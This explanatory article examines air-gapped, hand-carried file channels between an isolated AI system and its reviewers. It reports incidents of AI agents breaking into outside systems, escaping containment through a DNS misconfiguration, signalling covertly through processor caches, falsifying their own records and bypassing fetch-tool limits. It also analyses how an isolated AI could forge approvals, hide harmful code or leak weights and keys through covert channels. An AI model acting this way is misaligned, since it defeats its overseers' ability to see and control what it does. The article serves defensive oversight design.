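# Carrying files by hand between an AI system and its reviewers: what gets through, what can be forged, and how it is audited

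## What is a hand-carried channel, and why would an AI system have one?

A hand-carried channel is a path between two unconnected computers on which files move only when a person moves them, either on a storage device such as a USB stick or by copying and pasting. Armed forces, power plants and stock exchanges have long kept some of their computers off all outside networks, and their staff carry files across on disks and sticks, a practice nicknamed "sneakernet". An AI system can be isolated in the same way. The people who review its work then see only what someone carries out to them, and the system receives their questions, comments and approvals only when someone carries them in. This two-way exchange is called the backchannel.

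There is very little research on hand-carried channels with an AI system at one end. Most of what people know about carrying files safely comes from classified networks, industrial plants, elections and key ceremonies (formal, witnessed sessions where an organisation creates its most important cryptographic keys). Some of that experience applies to AI, but some may not, because an AI system can compose its own reports, unlike the computer in a turbine hall.

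### Parties, files and a few terms

In a hand-carried channel, a person called the carrier moves files between the AI system and its reviewers, and may or may not read them. A release authority, which can be a person or a committee, decides whether each file may cross. In a small team, the carrier and the release authority may well be the same person, which saves time but removes a check.

An outbound file goes from the AI system to its reviewers, and a return file goes from the reviewers to the AI system. Which direction is the greater concern depends on what the barrier protects. On classified networks, the concern is that secrets will leak, so files enter with few checks and leave with many. Industrial safety systems often do the opposite, letting readings out freely and closely checking anything that comes in. An AI system under review poses risks in both directions, because an outbound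 file may contain harmful code or confidential information, and a return file may contain instructions that the system will act on.

The barrier is an air gap, the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between two systems. Many computers come with wireless hardware, so whoever builds an air gap has to disable or remove it. Firewalls and sandboxes, which are software enclosures that restrict what a program can reach, are weaker because they can leave a physical connection in place and rely on rules to control what uses it. Some sites replace the person carrying files with a machine, either a data diode, which is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, or a guard, which checks each item against fixed rules before letting it pass.

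Carried files are often checked with a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file that changes if the file changes. With the common method SHA-256, the value is 64 characters long whether the file holds one word or a feature film, and altering a single letter produces a completely different value. Two people can confirm that they hold the same file by reading their hashes to each other over the telephone. A hash cannot identify an author, because anyone who swaps the file can compute the hash of the replacement and put that on the stick too.

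A digital signature lets the receiver check who signed a file and that it has not changed since. The sender makes the signature from the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A file is unauthenticated if the receiver cannot verify its sender and content. A careful site also sends a manifest with each transfer, listing every file with its hash, sender and place in the sequence. The site keeps a transfer log of who moved which file, from where to where, when, why and how.

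### An isolated AI system, or an isolated user

People set up hand-carried channels with AI in two arrangements. In the first, the AI system is behind the air gap and its reviewers work on ordinary connected machines. The gap keeps the system from acting on the outside world and protects its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. In the second, the AI service runs on the internet and the user's machine is isolated, usually because it holds code or records that the owner does not want to expose.

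One example of an isolated user is someone running MethodAtlas on a machine with no outgoing connection. The tool labels the automated tests in a software project that bear on security, and it can get the labels from an AI model, normally over the network. Accenture's *Manual AI Workflow*, a page of the tool's documentation, describes how to get the same output on an isolated machine.

On the isolated machine, the program first writes one text file for each group of tests. Each file contains a complete prompt, including the relevant source code, and the program puts an empty answer file beside it. An operator carries the prompt files to a computer with internet access, pastes each prompt into a chat window, and saves the reply in the matching answer file. The operator then carries the answer files back to the isolated machine, where the program reads them and produces its table. The operator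 can paste in the whole reply because the program takes the first block of structured data it finds and ignores the text around it.

Accenture gives other reasons for carrying files by hand besides a missing network. Some organisations require a person to review and approve whatever goes to an AI provider, and the operator who carries the files can also do this. Others want to use a chat service that has no API, or to compare several providers before committing to one.

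Although the workflow is simple, it already has most of the weak points of a hand-carried channel. No step checks who wrote an answer file. The file name links each answer to its question, and the program can't detect whether an operator has edited the reply or written one from scratch, as long as the format is right. If the operator forgets an answer, the scan continues and leaves those columns of the table blank. An optional setting inserts the AI-written labels directly into the source files, so text that crossed the gap by copy and paste can end up in the code that the gap was meant to protect. These weaknesses matter little for labels on software tests, but they would matter a lot for approvals of an AI system's own actions.

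### Why isolation matters now

Isolating the AI system itself became a practical question in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI responded by pausing the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could, among other things, execute code. It then cut off all frontier models in training from the live internet and built what it calls an offline world, a cached and indexed copy of web pages where a model can practise browsing, searching and using applications without touching a real site. OpenAI published its account on 23 October 2026 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

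By that date a model had already escaped the offline world. It got out on 20 September through a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address-lookup service, according to the company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). (IANS's *Rogue AI threat* gives the date as 2 September, which looks like a mistake.) OpenAI paused frontier training, had teams of its models with the strongest hacking skills search for more holes, and resumed training on 1 October.

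OpenAI says those teams found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the company's monitors. They did find previously unknown software flaws and ways to break out of virtual machines, the simulated computers that separate a program from the hardware underneath. They also found a way for supposedly separate agents to signal to one another. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that one agent manipulates data in a processor's cache, and another times how long the data takes to load. OpenAI says it has fixed several of the virtual-machine flaws and added checks for models that try to collaborate.

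The policy was still in place on 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) repeated that frontier training should run with no live internet access. OpenAI has made any return to live access conditional on better safeguards, though Engadget notes that it did not describe those safeguards.

Anthropic acted two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, on a different part of its work. In July it had disclosed three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access in those cases to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported four more kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands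 on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic nevertheless extended its cutoff of live internet access to all internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic's measure applies to testing models, whereas OpenAI's applies to training them.

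The use of URL shorteners is probably the most relevant of the four to a backchannel. Anthropic had put a length limit on some of its fetch tools to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks, as Search Engine Journal explains, and several models used URL shorteners to get more through than the company meant to allow. An isolated system with a backchannel has a similar opening that is deliberately kept narrow.

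Offline training falls short of an air gap, and it does not imply that anyone carries files by hand. OpenAI describes using sandboxes, virtual machines, and network and cloud perimeters to cut the whole cluster off from the internet. These barriers are set up through configuration, and staff can work inside them over a private network. In remarks to Fortune that Lowyat.NET relays in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said that physically separating AI data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world. He doubted that the added security would justify the cost.

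Adler's objection assumes that the researchers must go to the machine, but a hand-carried channel would bring the files to them. Its main attraction is that it works across an air gap, which has far fewer settings to get wrong. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July and OpenAI's escape of 20 September, both described above, each began with a misconfiguration. The drawbacks are delay and a new dependence on whoever carries the files.

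### An invented example

In this invented and deliberately simple example, an AI system runs on a computer in a locked room, with no network connection to anything outside. It writes two files: a report on its recent work, and a code change, which is a list of lines to add to and remove from a program that runs in the same room. A carrier copies both to a 64 GB USB stick and takes it to the reviewers, who have ordinary office computers in another building. The carrier makes the round trip at 09:00 and 17:00 every day, and brings back whatever the reviewers have ready. After reading the report and the code, one reviewer writes a text file containing only the word "approved". The carrier copies that file onto the isolated computer, and a small script there installs the code change. To begin with, nobody signs, hashes or logs anything.

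### Who could do what

The best available account of the dangers is in a paper about human oversight in general. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats the oversight of an AI system as if it were a piece of software and applies threat modelling to it, a standard exercise in which security staff examine their own system as an attacker would. Several of the team work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The paper's analysis is theoretical, with no experiment, and its diagram doesn't include a carrier, so the discussion of carried files below extends its model.

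They first describe how data flows. Users send inputs to the AI system, receive its outputs, and can report problems directly to the overseers. The AI system sends monitoring data to the overseers, who respond with interventions ranging from a correction to a shutdown. The overseers pass this data to their own software, which helps them decide. They also report to superiors, who give them instructions, and an outside advisory board supplies guidelines.

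Five privilege boundaries, where the rights to act or intervene change, cross these flows. They lie between users and the AI system, users and overseers, the AI system and overseers, overseers and superiors, and overseers and the advisory board. A hand-carried channel crosses the boundary between the AI system and its overseers and adds a person there to carry the files. The paper's privilege levels do not cover this carrier, who has custody of every file but no authority over any of them.

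Ditz and colleagues start with the three things computer security usually protects (confidentiality, integrity and availability) and add four conditions that overseers need to be effective. Epistemic access means that they understand what the AI system is doing, and causal power means that they can change it. Self-control means that nobody else is steering their decisions, and fitting intentions means that they want what the oversight is meant to achieve. In the invented example, the reviewers get nearly all their epistemic access from outbound files. Apart from telephoning someone to shut the system down, they can exercise causal power only through return files, which travel on the same stick.

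The paper uses an established checklist of threats, STRIDE, whose letters stand for spoofing (acting under a false identity), tampering, repudiation (performing forbidden operations that the system fails to track), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A forged "approved" would fall under several of these, because the forger poses as a reviewer (spoofing), the code in the locked room changes (tampering), and the AI system obtains a permission that nobody gave it (elevation of privilege).

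An air gap rules out some of an outsider's usual attacks. Two on the paper's list, intercepting traffic between the two sides and flooding the overseers' network until they cannot intervene, need a network between the AI system and its overseers. An outsider can still steal the stick and read it, swap it for another, or keep the carrier from arriving, which blocks interventions just as a flooded network would. Phishing for passwords also still works, since the reviewers' own machines are online. An outsider can even attempt a prompt injection without going near the building, by planting text in a document that the reviewers will attach to a return file. A prompt injection is text in material an AI system reads that the system follows as an instruction, though its author had no authority to give one.

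A "man in the middle", in security jargon, is an attacker who secretly gets between two parties to read, relay or alter what they send. A carrier doesn't have to get in secretly, because the job already puts them there. A dishonest one could copy the report for a competitor, change a line of the code after the AI system has written it, fail to deliver the reviewers' objections, or deliver yesterday's "approved" with today's code change. A carrier can also be bribed or coerced, as Ditz and colleagues discuss for the overseers themselves. Bribery corrupts a person's intentions, coercion takes away their self-control, and in either case someone who can edit the log files can hide what happened.

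Carelessness is probably a more common problem day to day than deliberate misconduct. A tired carrier might bring the previous draft, forget one of two files, or plug the stick into a home laptop on the way. Such mistakes can go unnoticed. In MethodAtlas, for example, a forgotten answer produces a blank cell and no error.

Honest, competent reviewers can still have compromised computers. These computers are on the connected side, so an attacker who cannot get near the locked room can try to break into them from anywhere. Malicious software on a reviewer's computer can copy each outbound file as the reviewer opens it, display a harmless version of the code change in place of the real one, alter the return file after the reviewer has saved it, or add another file to the stick. The reviewer sees an ordinary screen and has no reason to suspect anything. Ditz and colleagues identify the flow between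 the overseers and their own software as one of the two main targets for anyone seeking information, along with the flow between the AI system and the overseers.

Older experience with carried files helps least when the AI system itself misbehaves. Ditz and colleagues point to research suggesting that current language models are capable of scheming, or pursuing goals their users did not intend. They imagine an agent that uses badly secured connections to its tools to steal an overseer's credentials and then acts as the overseer, or one that rewrites log files to hide what it did. OpenAI's models have found ways past their containment, including the DNS escape and the signalling through processor caches, but these used a network or shared hardware rather than a carried file.

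An air gap puts the reviewers' passwords out of such a system's reach. But the system still writes every outbound file, so it can omit an awkward result from the report or hide a harmful function in a long code change that someone may later run on a connected machine. The system may also be able to write to the folder where return files arrive. In that case, if the installing script in the invented example checks only for a file containing the word "approved", the system can write that file itself, without a carrier or reviewer.

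## How much can pass through the channel, and how quickly?

Even if every file is genuine and the carrier is honest, the channel in the invented example limits what the two sides can learn from each other. A full USB stick holds far more than the reviewers have time to read, and any back-and-forth has to fit into two trips a day.

### What the stick holds and what a person can read

Two trips a day with a 64 GB stick move up to 128 GB a day in each direction. A reviewer who reads for five hours a day at 250 words a minute covers 75,000 words, or about 450 kB at roughly six bytes per English word (five letters and a space). The stick can therefore carry roughly 280,000 times as much plain text in a day as one reviewer can read.

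A speed of 250 words a minute is slightly above average. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, or 52,500 to 90,000 words in five hours, and people reading in a second language are slower. Brysbaert cites an earlier review that found speeds above 1,000 words a minute impossible without a severe loss of understanding. Even at 1,000 words a minute, the stick would hold about 71,000 times as much text as someone could read in five hours.

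These speeds are for ordinary prose. Checking a code change is probably slower, because the reviewer has to work out how each line affects the rest of the program. But much of what fills a stick is data that nobody would read line by line, and a reviewer can sample it or run a program over it. The ratio shows how much can cross unread.

A software company had the same shortage of reviewers even without an air gap. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized firm whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The share of changes on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented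 on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, though the paper treats this as a correlation.

This decline would be hard to detect through a hand-carried channel, because a return file containing only "approved" looks the same whether the reviewer spent three hours on the code or ten seconds. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) states that approval given as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

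*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that human review capacity does not scale, so the queue grows as agents write faster. It proposes that a second, independent agent review the code, with people stepping in only when that agent is unsure or a change crosses a set risk threshold. The figures from He and colleagues support the paper's account of the problem more strongly than its proposed solution. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise as automated review took over at the company, but that measure misses many defects.

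### How long an answer takes

The carrier in the example leaves the locked room at 09:00 and 17:00. If the AI system writes a question at 09:30, the question waits seven and a half hours for the 17:00 trip. If a reviewer answers before 09:00 the next morning, the answer arrives on the 09:00 trip, 23.5 hours after the system wrote the question, even if the answer took only a minute to write. If it misses that trip, it arrives at 17:00, after 31.5 hours. These figures ignore the walk between the buildings.

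A question written half an hour earlier or later can have a very different wait:

| Question written | Leaves | Answer catches the next trip | Answer catches the trip after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:55 | 09:00 | 8 h 5 min | 24 h 5 min |
| 09:30 | 17:00 | 23 h 30 min | 31 h 30 min |
| 16:55 | 17:00 | 16 h 5 min | 24 h 5 min |

The number of exchanges in a week is limited separately. A trip ends when the carrier returns with an answer, so a follow-up question has to wait for the next trip. Each exchange therefore uses two trips. With fourteen trips a week, a conversation in which every question depends on the previous answer can have at most seven exchanges. If the reviewers always miss a trip, each exchange uses three trips and the maximum falls to four. A stick with more capacity would not raise the seven-exchange maximum, but a third daily trip would raise it to ten.

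Dave's master's thesis, *Air-Gapped Network*, describes carrying storage media by hand as cheap and high in throughput but slow to deliver. Dave built an automatic alternative that uses data diodes to move files between isolated and connected networks. In tests, it moved a hundred 1 MB text files out of the isolated network in 65 seconds and a hundred into it in 139 seconds. Checking the incoming files for malware took most of the extra time.

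### Feedback on work that has moved on

When every exchange takes a day, both sides send their questions in batches. An AI system might put twelve questions in one file, and the reviewers might add instructions for cases they foresee, such as restoring the old version if a test fails. Batching works well for unrelated questions but badly when each question depends on the last answer, because the sender has to cover every branch in advance. A chain of three yes-or-no questions requires writing out seven, and a chain of ten requires 1,023. Batches also take longer to read, and if the carrier loses the file, all twelve questions are lost.

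A system that keeps working while it waits for an answer, finishing one piece of work every half hour, will finish 47 pieces during a 23.5-hour wait and 63 during a 31.5-hour wait. The reviewer's correction may then apply to a paragraph that the system has deleted, or to a function that ten others now depend on. Reviewers can at least prevent confusion about which version they read by quoting its hash.

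*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) contains a formal model of an agent that receives each observation of its surroundings a fixed number of steps late. Until the first observation arrives, the agent has only the record of its own actions. After that, observations arrive regularly but always describe the past. Reviewers' comments carried by hand are delayed in much the same way, except that the delay varies and some comments never arrive.

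In the model in Luo and Ding's *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026), error grows faster than the gap between reviews. An AI agent builds something in stages for a person whose wishes it only partly knows. In the simplest version, a piece written r stages after the last review has an expected squared error of σ²r, where σ² is the uncertainty that each stage adds. Over a gap of d stages, the errors add up to σ²d(d+1)/2, so doubling the gap from four stages to eight more than triples the total, from 10σ² to 36σ². A review then removes a fixed fraction of this accumulated error.

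Reviewing also takes effort, and in the model that effort grows with each stage because the reviewer has more to read. Luo and Ding prove that, under their assumptions, the best schedule for a fixed number of reviews never shortens the gaps between them as the work proceeds. In practice, that usually means reviewing more often early on and less often later.

The experiments tested this on two tasks, each with ten stages and three reviews. Language models played the human reviewers and also scored the results, so the experiments provide no evidence about real people. In the first task, an agent built ten web pages. Reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 led to an average score of 7.74 out of 10 and required 10 units of reading. Reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 led to a score of 6.58 and required 24 units, while having no reviews led to 4.36. Reviewing only after stages 1, 2 and 3 was no better than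 reviewing late, with a score of 6.21. The second task was writing the related-work sections of 40 research papers. Late reviews scored almost the same as the best schedule (5.05 against 5.06) but required 60% more reading.

A hand-carried channel tends to produce the late schedule by accident. The carrier travels at set times, so a fast system may complete all ten stages between two trips, and its reviewers then see the work only when it is finished. One remedy is to have the system write a short plan, send it out on the next trip and do something else until the comments return. This matters more with a hand-carried channel because an answer takes a day, whereas the agent in the model stops for each review and gets the comments immediately.

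If the system has nothing else to do, it must wait or guess. Waiting for an answer to the question written at 09:30 takes at least 23.5 hours. If the system guesses with an 80% chance of being right, it loses a fifth of that time on average, or 4.7 hours of work. Guessing therefore loses less time, but a wrong guess may also do harm before the answer arrives. Guessing is reasonable for the wording of a report, which the system can rewrite, but not for deleting the only copy of a dataset.

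*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) objects to slow review more generally, arguing that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors from its output alone and that someone has to judge its actions as it carries them out. Isolation answers part of this objection, since a system in a locked room cannot send an email or make a payment while its reviewers are asleep, though it can still damage whatever is in the room with it. Reviewers can ask for logs of its actions as well as its results, but they would read the logs a day late, and the time to read them would come out of the same five hours.

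### What silence means

Suppose the AI system sends out a code change on Monday and has heard nothing by Wednesday. The reviewers may have read it and had no objections, or they may not have opened it yet. The carrier may have lost the file on the way out or the reply on the way back. The AI system cannot tell which of these happened, and they call for different responses.

*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) gives an example of what happens when a program assumes, without confirmation, that its request arrived. An employee database sends a secret pay system a request to calculate the week's wages, then resets the hours worked to zero. To stop secrets from leaking, a filter blocks every real reply from the pay system and immediately returns an empty one, so the database can't tell whether its request arrived. If the request was lost, the database resets the hours anyway, and the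 correct figure may be gone before the pay system reads it. With a proper acknowledgement, the database could have repeated the request or left the hours alone.

The system Dave built sends acknowledgements across an air gap. A data diode carries data in only one direction, so the receiver cannot reply over the same link. Each request to send a file gets an identification number, and software on the receiving side records the outcome. Every two minutes, another program collects the latest records and sends them back as a separate transfer in the opposite direction. The sender's side copies them into its own database, where the application that sent the file can use the request's number to look up the outcome.

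In the thesis's tests, the malware checker successfully processed only 91 of 100 Word documents, each 1 MB, that were sent into the isolated network at once. Without a status for each file, the sender would not know which nine to ask about. But when Dave switched off the log database, files kept arriving while the status service reported incorrect statuses. None of these tests involved an AI system or a person carrying files, though the basic arrangement still applies.

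On a hand-carried channel, an acknowledgement has to wait for the next trip. The receipt for a file sent at 17:00 on Monday can come back at 09:00 on Tuesday, long before anyone has reviewed the file. "Received" means the file wasn't lost. "Not yet read, answer expected Thursday" means that nobody has approved anything, and gives the system a date to plan around. Only "Read, no objection" should count as consent. If no receipt arrives, the sender resends the file, because it can't tell a lost file from a lost receipt. Sequence numbers let the receiver spot a missing file or discard a duplicate.

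Receipts can't confirm every message, because the last message in any exchange has no receipt. Both sides therefore need a rule, before they start, for what to do when no reply arrives. In the invented example, the safe rule is that the script never installs a code change without a positive answer, however long it waits.

### Data that the reader does not see

Even reviewers with enough time to read every visible word can miss data that a file contains but the program displaying it does not show. Dave concedes that a human approver may let sensitive content through this way, and recommends adding software that looks for it. Converting files to simpler formats removes some of the places where such data can be hidden.

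In the classic treatment of the problem, *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson describes a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else owns and wants to be sure the program cannot pass the data to that owner. Lampson points out that a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong answers.

Lampson distinguishes three kinds of path through which a program can leak information. The first is storage that the program can write to and an outsider can read. The second is a legitimate channel, such as the bill for the service, since the owner has to receive a copy. The third is a covert channel, one not intended for communication, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. Forbidding the program all contact with other programs would close every path, but Lampson calls this quite impractical.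 Total isolation is also impractical for an AI system under review, because its reviewers need to read its output.

An air gap closes most of the storage and covert paths to the outside, but the outbound files remain. They correspond to Lampson's bill, and he would let the customer decide what goes on it. Restricting the bill's form can cut a leak to a few bits or tens of bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, but eliminating the leak takes much more work. For covert channels, he suggests that a customer who can tolerate some leakage may find it easier to limit the channels' capacity than to close them.

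Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably, and a similar limit applies to files carried by hand. A form with ten yes-or-no boxes can carry at most ten bits, whatever the system filling it in is trying to do. A 450 kB text file can hold up to 3.6 million bits, and a full 64 GB stick holds 512 billion. If an AI system's weights take up 1 TB, they could leave the room in eight days at 128 GB a day. If the release authority allowed out only the 450 kB that one reviewer can read in a day, the same weights would take about 6,000 years.

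A size limit protects small secrets far less well. A typical cryptographic key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which is about one part in 14,000 of a day's readable text. The US Defense Department's former standard for evaluating secure computers required an analysis of covert channels in its higher classes, B2 to A1, as a guide in *The Rainbow Books* explains. Yet the standard considered channels slower than one bit per second acceptable in most settings, and at one bit per second a 256-bit key gets out in just over four minutes.

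Moskowitz and Kang show that even a capacity of zero does not guarantee safety. In their example, a channel takes one unit of time to send the first bit, two to send the second, four to send the third, and doubles the time for each bit after that. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate falls towards zero as the message grows, and the capacity is zero by definition. A four-bit message still gets through without error in 15 units. They therefore propose a "small message criterion", which covers how many bits can leak, in what time and with what accuracy. Applying it to the locked room means basing the limit on the size of the smallest secret inside.

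Acknowledgements add to the leak. In the payroll example, the filter blocked replies because the secret side could have sent information through their timing. Moskowitz and Kang describe a device called the pump, which stands between the two sides, stores each message, and sends the acknowledgement itself after a partly random delay. A carrier with a fixed timetable does something similar, since the AI system cannot choose when its receipts arrive. Their wording can also be restricted. If the system must pick one of four fixed statuses for each return file, its choice carries at most two bits. If a simple script writes the receipt, the system need not have any choice.

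## Who decides what each side gets to see?

Someone chooses what goes on the stick before the carrier picks it up. In the invented example, the AI system chooses, because it writes the report. In a company, the staff who run the system would more likely choose, in response to requests from outside reviewers.

Whoever prepares the files can leave some out, black out passages in others, or send a summary in place of the original. A blacked-out passage shows reviewers where something is missing. They can't tell that a file was omitted unless they have a list of everything that exists, and a summary makes them depend on someone else's judgement of what matters. A matching hash does not help here, because it shows only that the chosen file arrived unchanged.

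### Six days at OpenAI

Reviewers were in this position in one well-documented case, although it involved no carried files. In July and August 2026, three outside researchers studied the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's premises, reading the records that OpenAI's staff gave them. Two, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for safety risks. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and worked under contract to METR.

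In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart, but that found a way to write to one another on a shared message board. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. The researchers worked mainly from transcripts, each of which records one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice, for a total of six days, and the set of transcripts grew.

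| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | Share of the agents' activity captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Search for signs of the break-in | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | The same search | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | Added a search for the message board's name | A bit over 90% |

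The first search looked for items such as Hugging Face's web address and the software flaws that the agents had used. Such a search finds the agents that broke in but tends to miss those that did the preparatory work. The search for the message board was simpler and broader, and it let the researchers follow messages from writer to reader and piece together the joint projects that led to the attack. They also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. In a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Cotra said that the team learned how the agents had organised themselves only on its last day on the premises.

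After the first visit, the researchers submitted a draft saying they could draw no confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how OpenAI had put the data together. They then offered OpenAI a choice between supplying broader data and publishing sooner with the gaps described. OpenAI chose to publish sooner, saying the full data would take much longer to assemble. It offered a larger set only after the second visit, when the researchers had evidence of how much was missing.

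### How to tell a complete record from a chosen one

That evidence came from comparing the transcripts with the contents of the message board, which OpenAI had also handed over. The researchers sorted the board's roughly 1.2 million entries into more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agent must have written each message, so a complete set of transcripts should have shown it being written. The researchers drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack, and found the writer of only three of those 15. A more careful search by OpenAI later found six. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 attack messages and traced 25% of them, a figure it considered slightly too low.

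Fifteen messages is a small sample, so the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but finding only three shows that the record is incomplete.

On the third visit, the researchers drew another 100 messages and searched the larger set for their authors. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the probable author of six more, but no author for the last one. One miss in 100 gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of messages came from agents outside the set. Because many of the transcripts had gaps, Wijk and colleagues put the share of activity captured lower, at a bit over 90%.

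The test worked because the researchers drew the sample themselves, from a record that the search for break-in steps had not influenced. The test cannot detect anything missing from both records. The message-board data came from one storage area. OpenAI estimated that this area held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through that software, but the researchers did not check the estimate carefully. Agents had also swapped some files through outside services.

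Reviewers of the system in the locked room could run a similar test. A program that the AI system cannot alter would number every action the system takes and send out a list with a hash for each entry. The reviewers would pick 20 numbers at random, and the carrier would bring those entries on the next trip. If staff had withheld a tenth of the entries, the sample would include at least one withheld entry about 88% of the time. Sending the hashes first stops anyone from rewriting an entry after learning that the reviewers want it. The test requires an extra exchange, which takes about a day in the example.

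### What OpenAI could keep out

The researchers could ask for data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They also could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this model and that its own researchers had no access either.

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the question of whether the break-in belonged to a wider pattern. Excluding the later events weakened the answers about the earlier ones, because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights that probably let them alter messages. The transcripts that might have shown whether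 they did were out of scope.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. It also allowed only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, citing intellectual property, whereas the private report to OpenAI contained more than 100. The researchers paraphrased other excerpts and marked the parts they were unsure they had understood. They left out one passage because it was not among the thirty and they did not trust themselves to paraphrase it.

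Redactions also prevent readers from checking the estimate of how much of the record was lost. Some agents' containers, the enclosed environments in which they ran, had reset and erased part of it. The researchers first calculated that the resets had erased the record of 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the board, then settled on 3 to 4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the lower figure. The researchers state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers have to take their word for this, though the researchers had seen the originals.

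Even the researchers saw most of the evidence in summary. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so a reviewer who reads 75,000 words a day would need ten days to read one million tokens, and more than 35 years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. The researchers therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

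These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. Wijk told the Times that the AI analysis was "very credulous". In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI-written summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers found no case of the model lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

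### Objections to the terms

Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research and a colleague of Greenblatt's, told the Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened. He thought the compromise of OpenAI's own systems was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, rejected the intellectual property argument. She said outside experts can examine nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also have secrets to protect, so AI companies could allow the same.

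Other critics objected that the investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony. In a letter of 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the investigation's access to any information.

METR had defended its work in the report, before most of this criticism appeared. The researchers took no payment apart from the credits. They acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that worry about discouraging future invitations had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions. But they stood by their conclusions on the questions in scope, and praised OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data when asked. OpenAI told the Times that the collaboration set an important precedent.

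METR's earlier assessment of four AI companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), also disclosed that any company could have dropped out silently before approving the release of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The companies had no right to approve the report itself. In June, by contrast, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

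METR's defence reasonably addresses doubts about the findings it published, but not Shlegeris's objection to what the agreement left out. The two return visits count in OpenAI's favour, but the researchers were not entitled to them. Without the third visit, they would have worked from less than a third of the activity.

OpenAI changed the terms in November, when it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that this falls short of the employee-like access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) One of the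 assessors, Apollo Research, says OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons and will choose which staff Apollo's team can interview.

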